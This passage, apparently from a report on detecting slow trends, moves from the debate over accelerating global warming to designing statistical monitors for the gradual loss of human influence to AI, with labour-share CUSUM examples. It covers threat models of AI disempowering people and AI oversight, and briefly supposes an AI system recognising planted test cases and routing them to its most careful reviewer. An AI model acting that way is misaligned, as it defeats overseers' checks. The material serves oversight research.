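Foster and Rahmstorf concede that some El Niño warmth may remain in 2023 and 2024, but they argue that the result does not depend on outliers because their adjustment already lowers the 2024 temperature. They also tried three El Niño indices and got nearly identical results. One index uses air pressure instead of sea temperature, so warming seas are unlikely to have distorted it. Three records lose their significance without 2023 and 2024, but dropping any two years from the end would increase the standard error by over 20%.

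The method does not show acceleration in every dataset. Skeptical Science recounts that Foster and Rahmstorf applied an earlier version to 1979–2010 and found steady warming of 0.16 °C per decade. But CICERO's *Global warming on a steady course* describes a different way of removing noise, which still showed a constant rate of about 0.2 °C per decade with data up to 2021.

Triacca and Pasini object that Foster and Rahmstorf's noise model leaves a seasonal pattern in the monthly data, which could produce false change points. The pattern hardly affects the bend test, which uses yearly averages. Triacca and Pasini allowed for the pattern and found almost the same dates. But they started from the same adjusted temperatures, so their result does not answer Lenssen's objection. Agreement among the five records does not answer it either. That agreement makes an error in one record an unlikely explanation,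 but all five measure the same weather and would contain the same leftover El Niño warmth.

An earlier warning, from M. T. Richardson, concerned natural variation more broadly. Foster and Rahmstorf report that he found significant acceleration in four of five adjusted records for 1980–2020 but judged the finding premature. He thought, based on climate simulations, that the usual uncertainty ranges were too narrow, and in 2022 he estimated that robust detection would be possible only from about 2026. Foster and Rahmstorf's records end two years before that. Their quadratic test allows for more persistent noise, but they do not directly address his argument from simulations.

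Lenssen also compared the trends in climate simulations for 2000–2012 and 2013–2025. The average rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade, but the ranges of the individual runs overlapped. The models therefore predict some acceleration, but natural variation can easily hide it. Foster's reply under the commentary mainly corrected the impression that he and Rahmstorf had predicted 1.5 °C of warming by 2030. They had said only that this would happen if the recent rate continued.

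Other measurements also suggest some acceleration. Air pollution has fallen, so fewer fine particles reflect sunlight. According to research that Foster and Rahmstorf cite, the trend in the net heating effect of human activity was 50% higher in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade. If the warming rate rose in proportion, it would now be about 0.27 °C per decade, close to the quadratic estimates. Tandon reports the same figure from an annual survey of climate indicators. Zeke Hausfather, who worked on that survey, told her that removing El Niño is "more of an art than a science" and doubted that human influence alone accounts for 0.35 °C.

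According to Tandon, the climate scientist Michael Mann sees no evidence of acceleration over the past ten years and attributes the recent heat spikes to El Niño. Beaulieu found the agreement among the records reassuring but said the acceleration might prove temporary. A significant bend shows that the rate differed over the past decade, but it doesn't show that the new rate will continue.

Another year of data did not settle the matter. In *How not to detect warming acceleration* (October 2026), Hausfather fitted a trend line with a bend to yearly temperatures through 2025. The warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade before 2012 to 0.35 °C afterwards (range 0.26 to 0.45 °C). He agrees that warming has sped up, but criticises a new paper by Jin and Pu that calls the change significant, because their test would often find acceleration in simulated climates that have none. *Spatial emergence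 of acceleration in global warming* (2026) reports that acceleration appears earlier in some regions, especially at high latitudes, than in the global average.

### Using known causes in other series

The same technique works for the lathe. Suppose half the variance in shaft diameter comes from differences in the hardness of the steel. If the inspector measures the hardness of each bar and subtracts its effect, σ falls by 29%. By the cube-root law, she then detects a slow drift about a fifth sooner, without measuring any more shafts.

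She must not subtract a cause that responds to the change she is looking for. The force on the cutting tool also affects the diameter, but it rises as the edge wears, so subtracting its effect would remove part of the drift.

She should also estimate the effect of hardness from the baseline and settle the correction before monitoring begins, so that she cannot choose the version that gives the most striking result. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated their effects from 1950–2024, which includes the disputed decade. Their smooth curve reduces the risk of confusing those effects with the trend, but estimating them from the years before 2013 and applying them to the later years would be a useful check.

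An analyst can estimate the effects of the known causes and the change in slope together, instead of subtracting those effects from the data first. The standard error of the change in slope then includes the uncertainty in the estimated effects. It still omits any error in the form of the model, which would occur if, for example, a strong El Niño warmed the planet by more than a straight-line relationship predicts.

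## What could be measured as human influence erodes

Climate scientists who test for faster warming have thermometer readings going back to 1850. Nobody has a comparable record of how much influence people have over society. To detect a slow loss of that influence to AI systems, an analyst needs one quantity measured the same way at regular intervals, ideally from before the change began. Researchers have proposed many quantities, but few have been tracked this way, and most of those measure how much people use AI rather than how much influence they keep.

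### How influence could slip away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
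2. Another reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
3. AI systems that do the same work better or more cheaply remove this need. Firms and governments that insist on using people fall behind competitors that do not.
4. People then lose leverage, and institutions can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly as instructed.
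5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar income and respond less to citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. They warn that redistribution could backfire for the same reason. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, citizens depend on that support but the government no longer needs their taxes.

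Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder scenario in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In their simple model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A control chart set up to detect falling wages would give no signal during most of that process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedbacks that make the decline worse. People who see it coming may organise against it, so the path could branch, reverse or jump. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and argue that resistance is hard because pressure on one system spills over into the others. The disagreement matters for monitoring because a drift that reverses gives a control chart much less evidence than one that continues.

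### The metrics that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues list metrics for each of the three areas they study:

| Area | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; a separate AI share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
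| Culture | The share of widely consumed content created mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads; tests of how well AI can sway emotions, write persuasively or create ideologies |
| State | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

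They also want to track effects that cross between areas, such as the use of AI in lobbying. Most entries still need a definition before anyone can count them. To measure the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, for example, a statistician would have to decide which decisions are major and how much human involvement a decision can have and still count as made by AI, and then persuade companies to report them.

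Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist and offer a more exact approach to decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and a minimal one has no member to spare. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. A five-seat loan committee that decides by majority shows what this adds to a simple head count:

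| Seats held by AI | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Each replacement lowers the human share by the same amount, but the third matters most because the humans can then no longer decide anything by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux also warn about agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that reach human decision-makers. If five people vote on a shortlist drawn up by AI, a count of seats would not show the change, because people still hold every seat.

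### Which series exist

Of these measures, labour's share of GDP has by far the longest history. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a quarterly version for businesses that begins in 1947 and so has more than 300 values. That version fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before today's AI systems, so a further fall would not by itself indicate that AI was the cause. Consumer spending, at about 70% of US GDP, provides a similar series for the demand side. National accounts don't show a separate share for AI, because what a company pays for AI services is recorded as the supplier's wages, profits and purchases.

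**Share of decisions.** Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked a sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The survey counts a firm that uses AI to tidy up emails the same as one that lets it set prices. More detailed information comes from the companies that sell AI. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) notes that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, launched its Economic Index in February 2025. The index separates conversations in which users hand over a task (automation) from those in which they work on it with Claude (augmentation).

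*The Agentic Economy* (2026) proposes a matrix of indicators, including AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data-centre electricity and job projections, on the grounds that no single series can capture the change. These figures are easier to obtain than a count of decisions, but they describe the growth of AI and do not show how much people still decide.

No statistical office publishes the share of widely consumed content that AI produces. Code is one of the few kinds of content for which anyone counts AI's contribution, and even there the result depends on the denominator. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published by The Next Web, reports that Anthropic's coding tool produced 2.6 million commits (saved changes) a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5% of public commits. That is about 1% of the 275 million commits a week that the whole site processed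 by mid-2026. An indicator of cultural influence would also have to weight content by its audience, because unread articles have very little influence, however many there are.

**Ability to reverse a decision.** This may be the most informative category, and no public series covers it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires them to keep the necessary expertise. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum discussion, suggests testing for rubber-stamping by sending human overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. If an organisation plants 100 faulty decisions a month and reviewers catch 80% of them, the standard error of the monthly catch rate is 4 percentage points. With 20 planted errors, it is 9 points. A reply points out that overseers may notice an error and still fail to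 act, for instance because they fear liability, so the test should also count errors corrected.

The longest series thus measures the outcome furthest from AI, and the most relevant one has yet to begin:

| What it captures | Nearest series | How often | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of income | Labour share, US businesses | Quarterly | 1947 |
| AI share of income | None | – | – |
| Human share of decisions | Census Bureau, share of firms using AI | Every two weeks | 2023 |
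| Human share of decisions | Anthropic Economic Index, automated share of use | Every few months | 2025 |
| Human share of widely consumed content | None; partial counts for code | Irregular | – |
| Ability to reverse a decision | None | – | – |

The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers indicators of gradual disempowerment, but gaps remain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact as struggling to keep pace.

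### Delegation or loss of influence

Suppose a bank lets an AI system handle small loan applications, and over two years the share decided by staff falls from 100% to 10%. That series alone is not enough to tell whether the bank has handed over a chore or lost control of its lending.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not show that people have been disempowered. They may still have effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If the bank's managers still set lending policy and can overrule the system, they may have as much influence as before. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make a similar point about individuals. Someone who has GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, and deferring to someone else's judgment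 can be sensible.

Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise the influence that people have because others need them. People can lose this influence while keeping every formal right. Loan officers who handle only a tenth of the applications have little leverage in a strike, and a bank that expects to automate that tenth too has little reason to train new ones. The managers' right to return lending to human staff becomes less useful each year if fewer people know how to do the work. Competition may also make the switch back too expensive, even for a bank that still has the staff.

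So much depends on whether people could take the decisions back, in practice and at a bearable cost. An analyst who has both the human share and the results of planted errors can tell apart cases that the share alone would confuse:

| Human share of decisions | Planted errors that staff correct | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady | Delegation with working oversight |
| Falling | Falling | Loss of influence |
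| Steady | Falling | Staff approve decisions that they no longer check |

The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on adoption statistics, because the share does not change. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and it does not measure who chose the lending policy.

Another proposed measure blurs the same distinction. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines a Dependency Ratio, which in effect divides the AI's solo performance by the joint performance of human and AI. If the AI scores 60 alone and 90 with a human, the ratio is 0.67. If a better AI scores 85 alone and 95 with the same human, the ratio is 0.89, which counts as "AI-dominated" even though the human may have the same authority in both cases.

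Delegation does not always increase. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that people rely too much on some automated systems and reject others after seeing them make mistakes, and concludes that researchers should look for where delegation occurs instead of assuming it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's Economic Index found that automated use of the company's chat service had overtaken augmented use. In November 2025, Anthropic found that the automated share had dropped by 4 percentage points to 45%, while the augmented share had risen by 5 points to 52%. This is evidence against a one-way shift toward automation. But Anthropic had also added features during that period, so the reversal may reflect changes in the software more than what users want to decide for themselves.

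### A rising trend in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues have come closest so far to a trend study of disempowerment. Two of them also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about whole societies, but this study is about individual users. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

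A chat transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The potential is moderate if a user regularly relies on Claude to say what is right or wrong, and severe if Claude confirms a delusion. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis.

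The most common severe problem in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 was potential distortion of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of them. Rates of moderate or severe potential problems ranged from under 1% in conversations about software development to about 8% in those about relationships and lifestyle.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look back further, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled over 500,000 of these by month, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and had the same Claude models rate them all with the same instructions.

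The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The four aggravating conditions also became more common, especially vulnerability. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, or taken actions they regretted, became more common in the summer and then declined towards the end of the period.

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. They consider several explanations:

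- **Who gives feedback.** Users who rate conversations are not typical, and their mix may have changed. As models improve, for example, fewer users complain about simple failures, and the remaining ratings contain a larger share of personal conversations.
- **What users disclose.** People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that users' lives simply became harder month after month.
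- **What users discuss.** Risky topics became more common. But the rates also rose within those topics, so the changing mix of topics cannot explain the whole increase.
- **Which model they use.** The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It unfolded over several months, however, and a release on its own would have produced more of a sudden step. New models may also have attracted different users.

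An example shows how strong the feedback effect could be. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 300 are complaints about simple failures and 35 of the rest have disempowerment potential, so the flagged share is 3.5%. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share rises to 4.4% (35 of 800), a relative increase of 25%.

The comparison within topics is the strongest evidence that more than the mix of topics changed. It cannot rule out shifts inside a topic, such as users moving from questions about wording an invitation to questions about leaving a spouse. The ratings are also fairly coarse. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the trend includes every conversation rated moderate or higher, so an error of one level can change whether a conversation is counted.

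The record is also very short for a detector, with at most 15 monthly values and no earlier period in which the rate was known to be stable. Asking users whether they feel disempowered might not help, because users gave flagged conversations more approval than average, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

### When the definition, the sample or the rater changes

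A new definition can create a jump that looks like a real change. The Census Bureau originally asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. In the middle of a four-year record, that jump would add 3 points a year to a fitted slope, unless the analyst fits the jump separately or the agency measures it by asking both versions of the question for a while.

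Changes in the sample are harder to spot because the question stays the same. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that people using its chat service mostly worked with Claude, while businesses connecting their software to Claude mostly handed over whole tasks. Suppose 45% of use is automated in the first group and 75% in the second. If business use grows from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall automated share rises from 48% to 54% even though neither group has changed its behaviour. The mix of countries matters too. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and India only 0.27 times as much. An analyst can reduce this problem by calculating the trend in each group and combining the results with fixed weights, but only for groups the provider reports.

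The measuring instrument may be an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

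A constant bias in the ratings would distort the level of the index more than its trend. A change of rating model is more serious, because a new model that gives AI more credit would produce a jump, just as a reworded survey question does. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by using the same models for every month. A company that publishes an index for years will eventually have to replace its rating model, but it can keep a sample of old records for both models to rate. The records could also change if AI agents start to write more of the messages and documents used to calculate the index.

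Checks against evidence that does not depend on a model's judgment are better still. In a study of its coding tool, Anthropic compared a model's description of each session with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Such logs cannot show who made the important decisions. Human raters could try to judge that, but they may not be reliable. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an Anthropic risk report by the evaluation organisation METR, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

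### A series that moves fast

For some indicators, interpreting a change is harder than detecting it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That rise is obvious without a CUSUM, but it is hard to say what it means for human influence.

The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, but no measured area had reached AL5.

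The index rises quickly partly because it counts tasks above a fixed line. The August figures fit a bell curve of automation levels with a standard deviation of about half a level. If the spread was the same in February, the average rose by about 0.85 levels over the six months. Another rise of that size would take the share of tasks at AL4 or above from 26% to about 85%. The index could therefore accelerate while the average level rises steadily, then slow once most tasks had crossed the line.

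The label also covers very different amounts of human influence. A researcher counts as supervising whether they choose the question, read the results carefully and reject half of them, or approve everything after a glance. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. If reviewers respond by spending less time on each change, human influence may decline without the index changing.

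Anthropic has published a few figures on oversight that bear more directly on this question. According to Mint, one of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans, or one for every 2,000 flagged records. A fall in that fraction could mean that the automated review had improved or that people had become less aware of what the agents were doing. To tell which, Anthropic could plant cases that ought to reach a human, then publish how many get there and how many of those the humans correct.

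## Designing a monitor for eroding human influence

A monitor of human influence is useful only if people can still act when it raises the alarm:

detection time + response time < time until the loss becomes irreversible

Suppose influence falls at a constant rate r per year, and people can no longer win it back once they have lost an amount L. They have L/r years before that happens. Halving the rate doubles this time but, by the cube-root law, makes the decline take only about 60% longer to detect, which leaves more time to respond. A faster decline leaves less time, yet a parliament still needs about as long to pass a law. An agency should therefore test its design against the fastest decline it considers plausible, as well as the slowest one that matters.

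Nobody knows L or r for human influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) assumes some values in a simulation of institutions that hand decisions to AI. Each year, the institutions lose up to 8% of their remaining capacity to contest those decisions through delegation, and another 9% through disuse. In the simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 12 years if erosion is faster and 40 to 50 years if it is slower.

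These rates have very weak support. They mix prison privatisation, the fading of individual skills and knowledge lost in manufacturing outsourcing. Sahoo's source for a monthly skill loss of 10–20% is a paper whose title begins "No temporal decay". A check against US budget data treats $150 billion of prevention spending as 86% of all federal spending in 2007, although the true total was in the trillions. Sahoo concedes that the calibration is uncertain. This section uses the rates only as scenarios.

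### A chart for the US labour share

Labour's share of output is an imperfect proxy for human influence, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists every quarterly value for the nonfarm business sector from 1947 to 2016. That is enough data to design a control chart and then test it on a real decline.

1. **Baseline.** The 216 quarters from 1947 to 2000 have an average of 63.0%, a standard deviation σ of 1.33 percentage points and a correlation φ of 0.91 between neighbouring quarters.
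2. **Smallest decline that matters.** The agency chooses 0.4 points a year, or 0.1 points a quarter. That adds up to 4 points in a decade.
3. **False alarms.** It accepts one every 400 quarters on average, which means a 10% chance of one in any ten years.
4. **Surprises.** From each quarter's deviation from 63.0%, it subtracts 0.91 times the previous quarter's deviation. The remainder is that quarter's surprise. Surprises are roughly independent, with a standard deviation of 1.33 × √(1 − 0.91²) = 0.55 points.
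5. **Evidence.** In the i-th quarter of the decline, the average surprise is 0.1 × (0.91 + 0.09i) points downwards. Dividing by 0.55, squaring and halving gives the evidence from that quarter. The running total reaches ln(400/n), the rough requirement for practical values of γ, after n = 29 quarters.

Detection therefore takes about seven years, by which time the share has fallen by 2.9 points. Other assumptions change the answer as follows:

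| Assumption changed | Quarters to detection |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| σ twice as large | 47 |
| σ half as large | 16 |
| A false alarm every 25 years (γ = 100) | 22 |
| A false alarm every 250 years (γ = 1,000) | 32 |
| The baseline's own slight decline counts as normal | 21 |

The last row needs explaining because the share was already falling by about 0.06 points a year before 2001. If the agency removes that slope, σ falls to 0.96 and φ to 0.83, and detection takes two years less. But the slope may itself be part of a slow cycle. *Endogenous labor share cycles* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2018) found that most of the variance in the US labour share comes from movements longer than the business cycle. *Labor Share and Growth in the Long Run* (Charpe, Bridji and McAdam, 2020) found cycles of 30 to 50 years in American, British and French records. A 54-year baseline contains only one or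 two such cycles, so even a φ of 0.91 may understate how far the share can wander by itself.

An agency that ignored the autocorrelation would expect detection in 15 quarters, but it would also get more false alarms than intended. An ordinary CUSUM on the raw values, with an allowance of 0.25σ and a threshold meant to give one false alarm per century, raises six false alarms between 1977 and 1997.

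To apply the time budget with invented figures, suppose a fall of 8 points from the starting level would be irreversible and a response takes five years.

| Decline (points a year) | Detection (years) | Detection plus response | Irreversible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The monitor fails only against the fastest decline, even though it detects that decline soonest. Better statistical methods would not help in that case, because the response alone takes the full five years.

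### The alarm of 2004

The agency now runs a downward CUSUM on the surprises, in units of 0.55 points. The allowance is again 0.25, and Siegmund's approximation gives a threshold of 6.85. Over the baseline the sum peaks at 5.5 in 1997 and never raises an alarm. From 2001 it climbs:

| Quarter | Labour share | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | 64.3% | 0 |
| Q4 2001 | 62.4% | 2.5 |
| Q4 2002 | 61.3% | 4.4 |
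| Q4 2003 | 60.5% | 6.3 |
| Q1 2004 | 60.0% | **7.4** |

The alarm comes 13 quarters after monitoring begins, rather than 29, because the share was falling by about 0.9 points a year, more than twice the rate assumed in the design. Most of the decline was still to come, since the share reached 56.0% at the end of 2011. The test makes the chart look better than it would in practice, because the baseline ends just where the fall begins and an analyst in 2004 would have had unrevised figures.

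An alarm does not identify the cause of a fall in the labour share. Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the forces behind the long decline. Some falls reverse. Ríos-Rull and Santaeulalia-Llopis (2010), in *Redistributive shocks and productivity shocks*, found that a productivity gain first lowers the labour share and then raises it by more than the initial drop, with a peak five years later. A fall during an AI-driven productivity boom could be the first half of that pattern, so an inquiry after an alarm should check for it.

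### Would a simple threshold do?

Instead of using surprises and cumulative sums, the agency could announce a threshold and raise the alarm when the labour share falls below it. The rule would be easy to understand, and nobody could accuse the statisticians of tuning it afterwards.

The objection is a good one for this series. With φ = 0.91, each quarter's deviation is a weighted sum of past surprises, with weights that shrink by 9% a quarter. The raw series is therefore an EWMA of the surprises with λ = 0.09, apart from a constant factor, so a threshold on the raw share is equivalent to an EWMA chart. A threshold of about 59.8% gives one false alarm per century. The share first falls below it in the first quarter of 2005, a year after the CUSUM alarm, which is a modest delay for such a simple rule.

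The agency still needs σ, φ and γ to choose the number. Sounding an alarm at every record low works badly. Between 1960 and 2000, this rule would have triggered alarms in 1965, 1976, 1983, 1985, 1994 and 1997, and the share recovered every time. Thresholds also do worse when the noise is independent, because one reading then carries no information about earlier ones.

A small data revision can also cancel an alarm. Suppose the agency had restarted the chart at the end of 2019, before the current generation of AI. The average share over the five quarters to that date was about 56.6%, based on index values from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and the equivalent threshold is 53.3%. In September 2026 the bureau reported a second-quarter share of 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), which would have triggered the alarm. Two months later, the bureau's revised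 index implied 53.4%, which would have cancelled it. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), released the same day, put the third-quarter share at 53.0%, the lowest since 1947, and this would have triggered the alarm again.

This alarm is weak evidence even without the revisions. In such a persistent series, an average over five quarters can easily be more than a percentage point from the long-run level, so the threshold could just as well have been 52% or 54.5%.

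### Which improvements buy the most time

An agency could shorten the seven-year delay by reducing the noise or monitoring more indicators. The table compares the reduction in delay under the cube-root law with the result for the labour-share design, assuming that all the indicators decline at the same rate relative to their noise.

| Improvement | Saving by the cube-root law | Quarters to detection (from 29) |
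|---|---|---|
| Half the noise | 37% | 16 |
| Eight indicators, independent noise | 50% | 12 |
| Eight indicators, noise correlation 0.3 | 27% | 20 |
| Any number of indicators, noise correlation 0.3 | at most 33% | at best 18 |

The design gains somewhat more than the law predicts because, with persistent noise, evidence at first grows more slowly than the cube of time.

Averaging eight indicators divides the variance of the noise by eight if the noise is independent. If the noise in each pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8, or 39% of its original value. Adding more indicators cannot bring it below 30%, while halving the standard deviation of the noise in a single indicator brings it to 25%. Recessions and booms affect many economic indicators at once, so some correlation is likely. An agency with one good series may therefore gain more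 by reducing its noise than by adding ten others.

Cleaning the data means subtracting the effects of known causes, as climate researchers do with El Niño. Productivity growth explains some of the labour share's swings, but the agency should not subtract its effect, because AI may raise productivity by replacing workers.

A more direct indicator can save far more time than either remedy. Suppose a planted-error test uses 100 faulty decisions a month, with a normal correction rate of 80% and monthly noise of 4 percentage points. Suppose also that the correction rate falls in proportion to the capacity in Sahoo's simulation, at the full rates of loss, and that the agency accepts one false alarm per century.

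| Scenario | Capacity lost per year | Detection (months) | Irreversible after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 16 | 40–50 |
| Middle | 17% | 7 | 15–20 |
| Fast | 30% | 5 | 8–12 |

With planted errors, more than seven years remain for the response even in the fast scenario. With the labour share's seven-year delay, as little as one year would remain. Planted errors do better because the agency controls the noise by choosing how many to plant, and because the indicator is closer to what people might lose. But the calculation assumes independent noise, and real reviewers have bad months in a row.

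### Adding indicators up or watching the worst one

Eight indicators help only if the agency combines them sensibly. It can divide each indicator by the size of its noise, reverse signs where needed so that a loss of influence always lowers the value, then add the indicators up and run one chart on the total. Or it can run a separate chart for each indicator and respond to the first alarm.

Running eight separate charts also makes a false alarm more likely. If each chart averages one per century, the chance of at least one in ten years is 55%, compared with 10% for a single chart. To bring the chance back to 10%, the agency must set each chart to average one false alarm in 800 years, which lengthens the detection time from 29 quarters to 36. The table assumes independent noise and the same rate of decline in every affected indicator.

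| Indicators that decline | One chart on the sum (quarters) | Eight separate charts (quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 12 | under 36 |
| Three | 27 | under 36 |
| Two | 37 | under 36 |
| One | 60 | 36 |

The sum is better when most indicators decline a little, because their small shifts add up while the noise partly cancels. When only one declines, the other seven add only noise. When several decline, the separate charts take less than 36 quarters because any of them may alarm first, but each chart still accumulates evidence from only its own indicator.

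Gradual disempowerment could take either form. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread between the economy, culture and the state, which favours the sum. If a single ministry handed over its decisions, the change would appear only in its own indicator, which favours separate charts. The agency can run both schemes and allot half of the permitted false alarms to each. Detection would then take about one quarter longer with the sum and two quarters longer with the separate charts, which seems worthwhile.

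A sum can also hide changes that offset each other. If people's share of routine decisions falls while their share of appeals rises at the same rate, the total stays flat. The agency can avoid this by adding up the eight downward CUSUMs instead of the readings. Each CUSUM restarts at zero when its indicator improves, so a gain in one indicator can't offset a loss in another. The new total needs its own threshold, which the agency can find by simulation. The agency should also publish the eight lines separately, since a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether little has changed or large changes have cancelled out.

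### What the institution has to supply

The agency must use a fixed baseline, calculated from data that predate the change it is looking for. If it compared the labour share with a moving average of the last ten years, a share falling steadily by 0.4 points a year would never be more than about 2 points below the average. The agency should also store the original data, because published figures are later revised.

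Those changes are large compared with the signal. Hiring Lab (2026) reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, based on the first official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) later put it at 53.7%, and its November index implies about 54.0%. A revision of 0.4 points equals a year of the decline assumed in the design. The November update also revised output and compensation back to 2021, so most of the data in a seven-year detection period could still change. Each time new figures arrive, the agency should rerun the chart from the start on both the old and new data and publish both results.

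Definitions have to stay fixed too. *Will the true labor share stand up?* (McAdam, Mućk and Growiec) found that the short-run movements, longer swings and trends of the US labour share can all vary substantially with the definition. A yearly version, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), was 5.5 points above the quarterly one in 1997 and 4.6 points above it in 2000. Revisions between the two publications may explain some of the change in the gap. An agency that switched versions in 1997 and linked them using only that year would have been almost a point off by 2000. The two versions should overlap for several years to show whether the gap between them is stable.

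Whoever takes the measurements must not depend on the systems or companies they monitor. This is fairly easy for the labour share, because statistical agencies collect payroll data from employers in every industry. It is harder for planted errors, because the team that writes them must be separate from both the reviewers and the AI supplier. The AI system must also not recognise the test cases and pass them to its most careful human reviewer.

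People need to agree on the alarm rule and the response in advance, when nobody yet knows whom they will affect. Otherwise, each alarm will lead to an argument about whether the threshold was right, which will delay the response. One workable sequence is to check the data within a quarter and hold a public inquiry into causes within a year. A temporary limit on further delegation then takes effect automatically unless the legislature votes against it. The early steps should require few resources, because false alarms will also trigger them.

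Finally, the agency should publish the chart's power, so that people know what to conclude when there is no alarm. A single test with a 10% false-alarm rate, run after ten years of steady decline, would detect a decline of 0.4 points a year about 98% of the time, but one of 0.2 points a year only about two thirds of the time. The CUSUM has somewhat less power at that date because it also tests at earlier dates, and errors in the baseline reduce the power further. A decade without an alarm would therefore be good evidence against the faster decline but would not rule out the slower one.

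### When no monitor is enough

A sceptic could still argue that statistics will fail when it matters, because people may lose influence in ways that nobody measures, the decline may speed up, or it may become irreversible before anyone can prove it is happening.

Labour share does not measure who drafts laws or what people read, so it can hold steady while human influence declines in those areas, whatever threshold the monitor uses. An agency can start tracking more series soon, before the decline affects their baselines.

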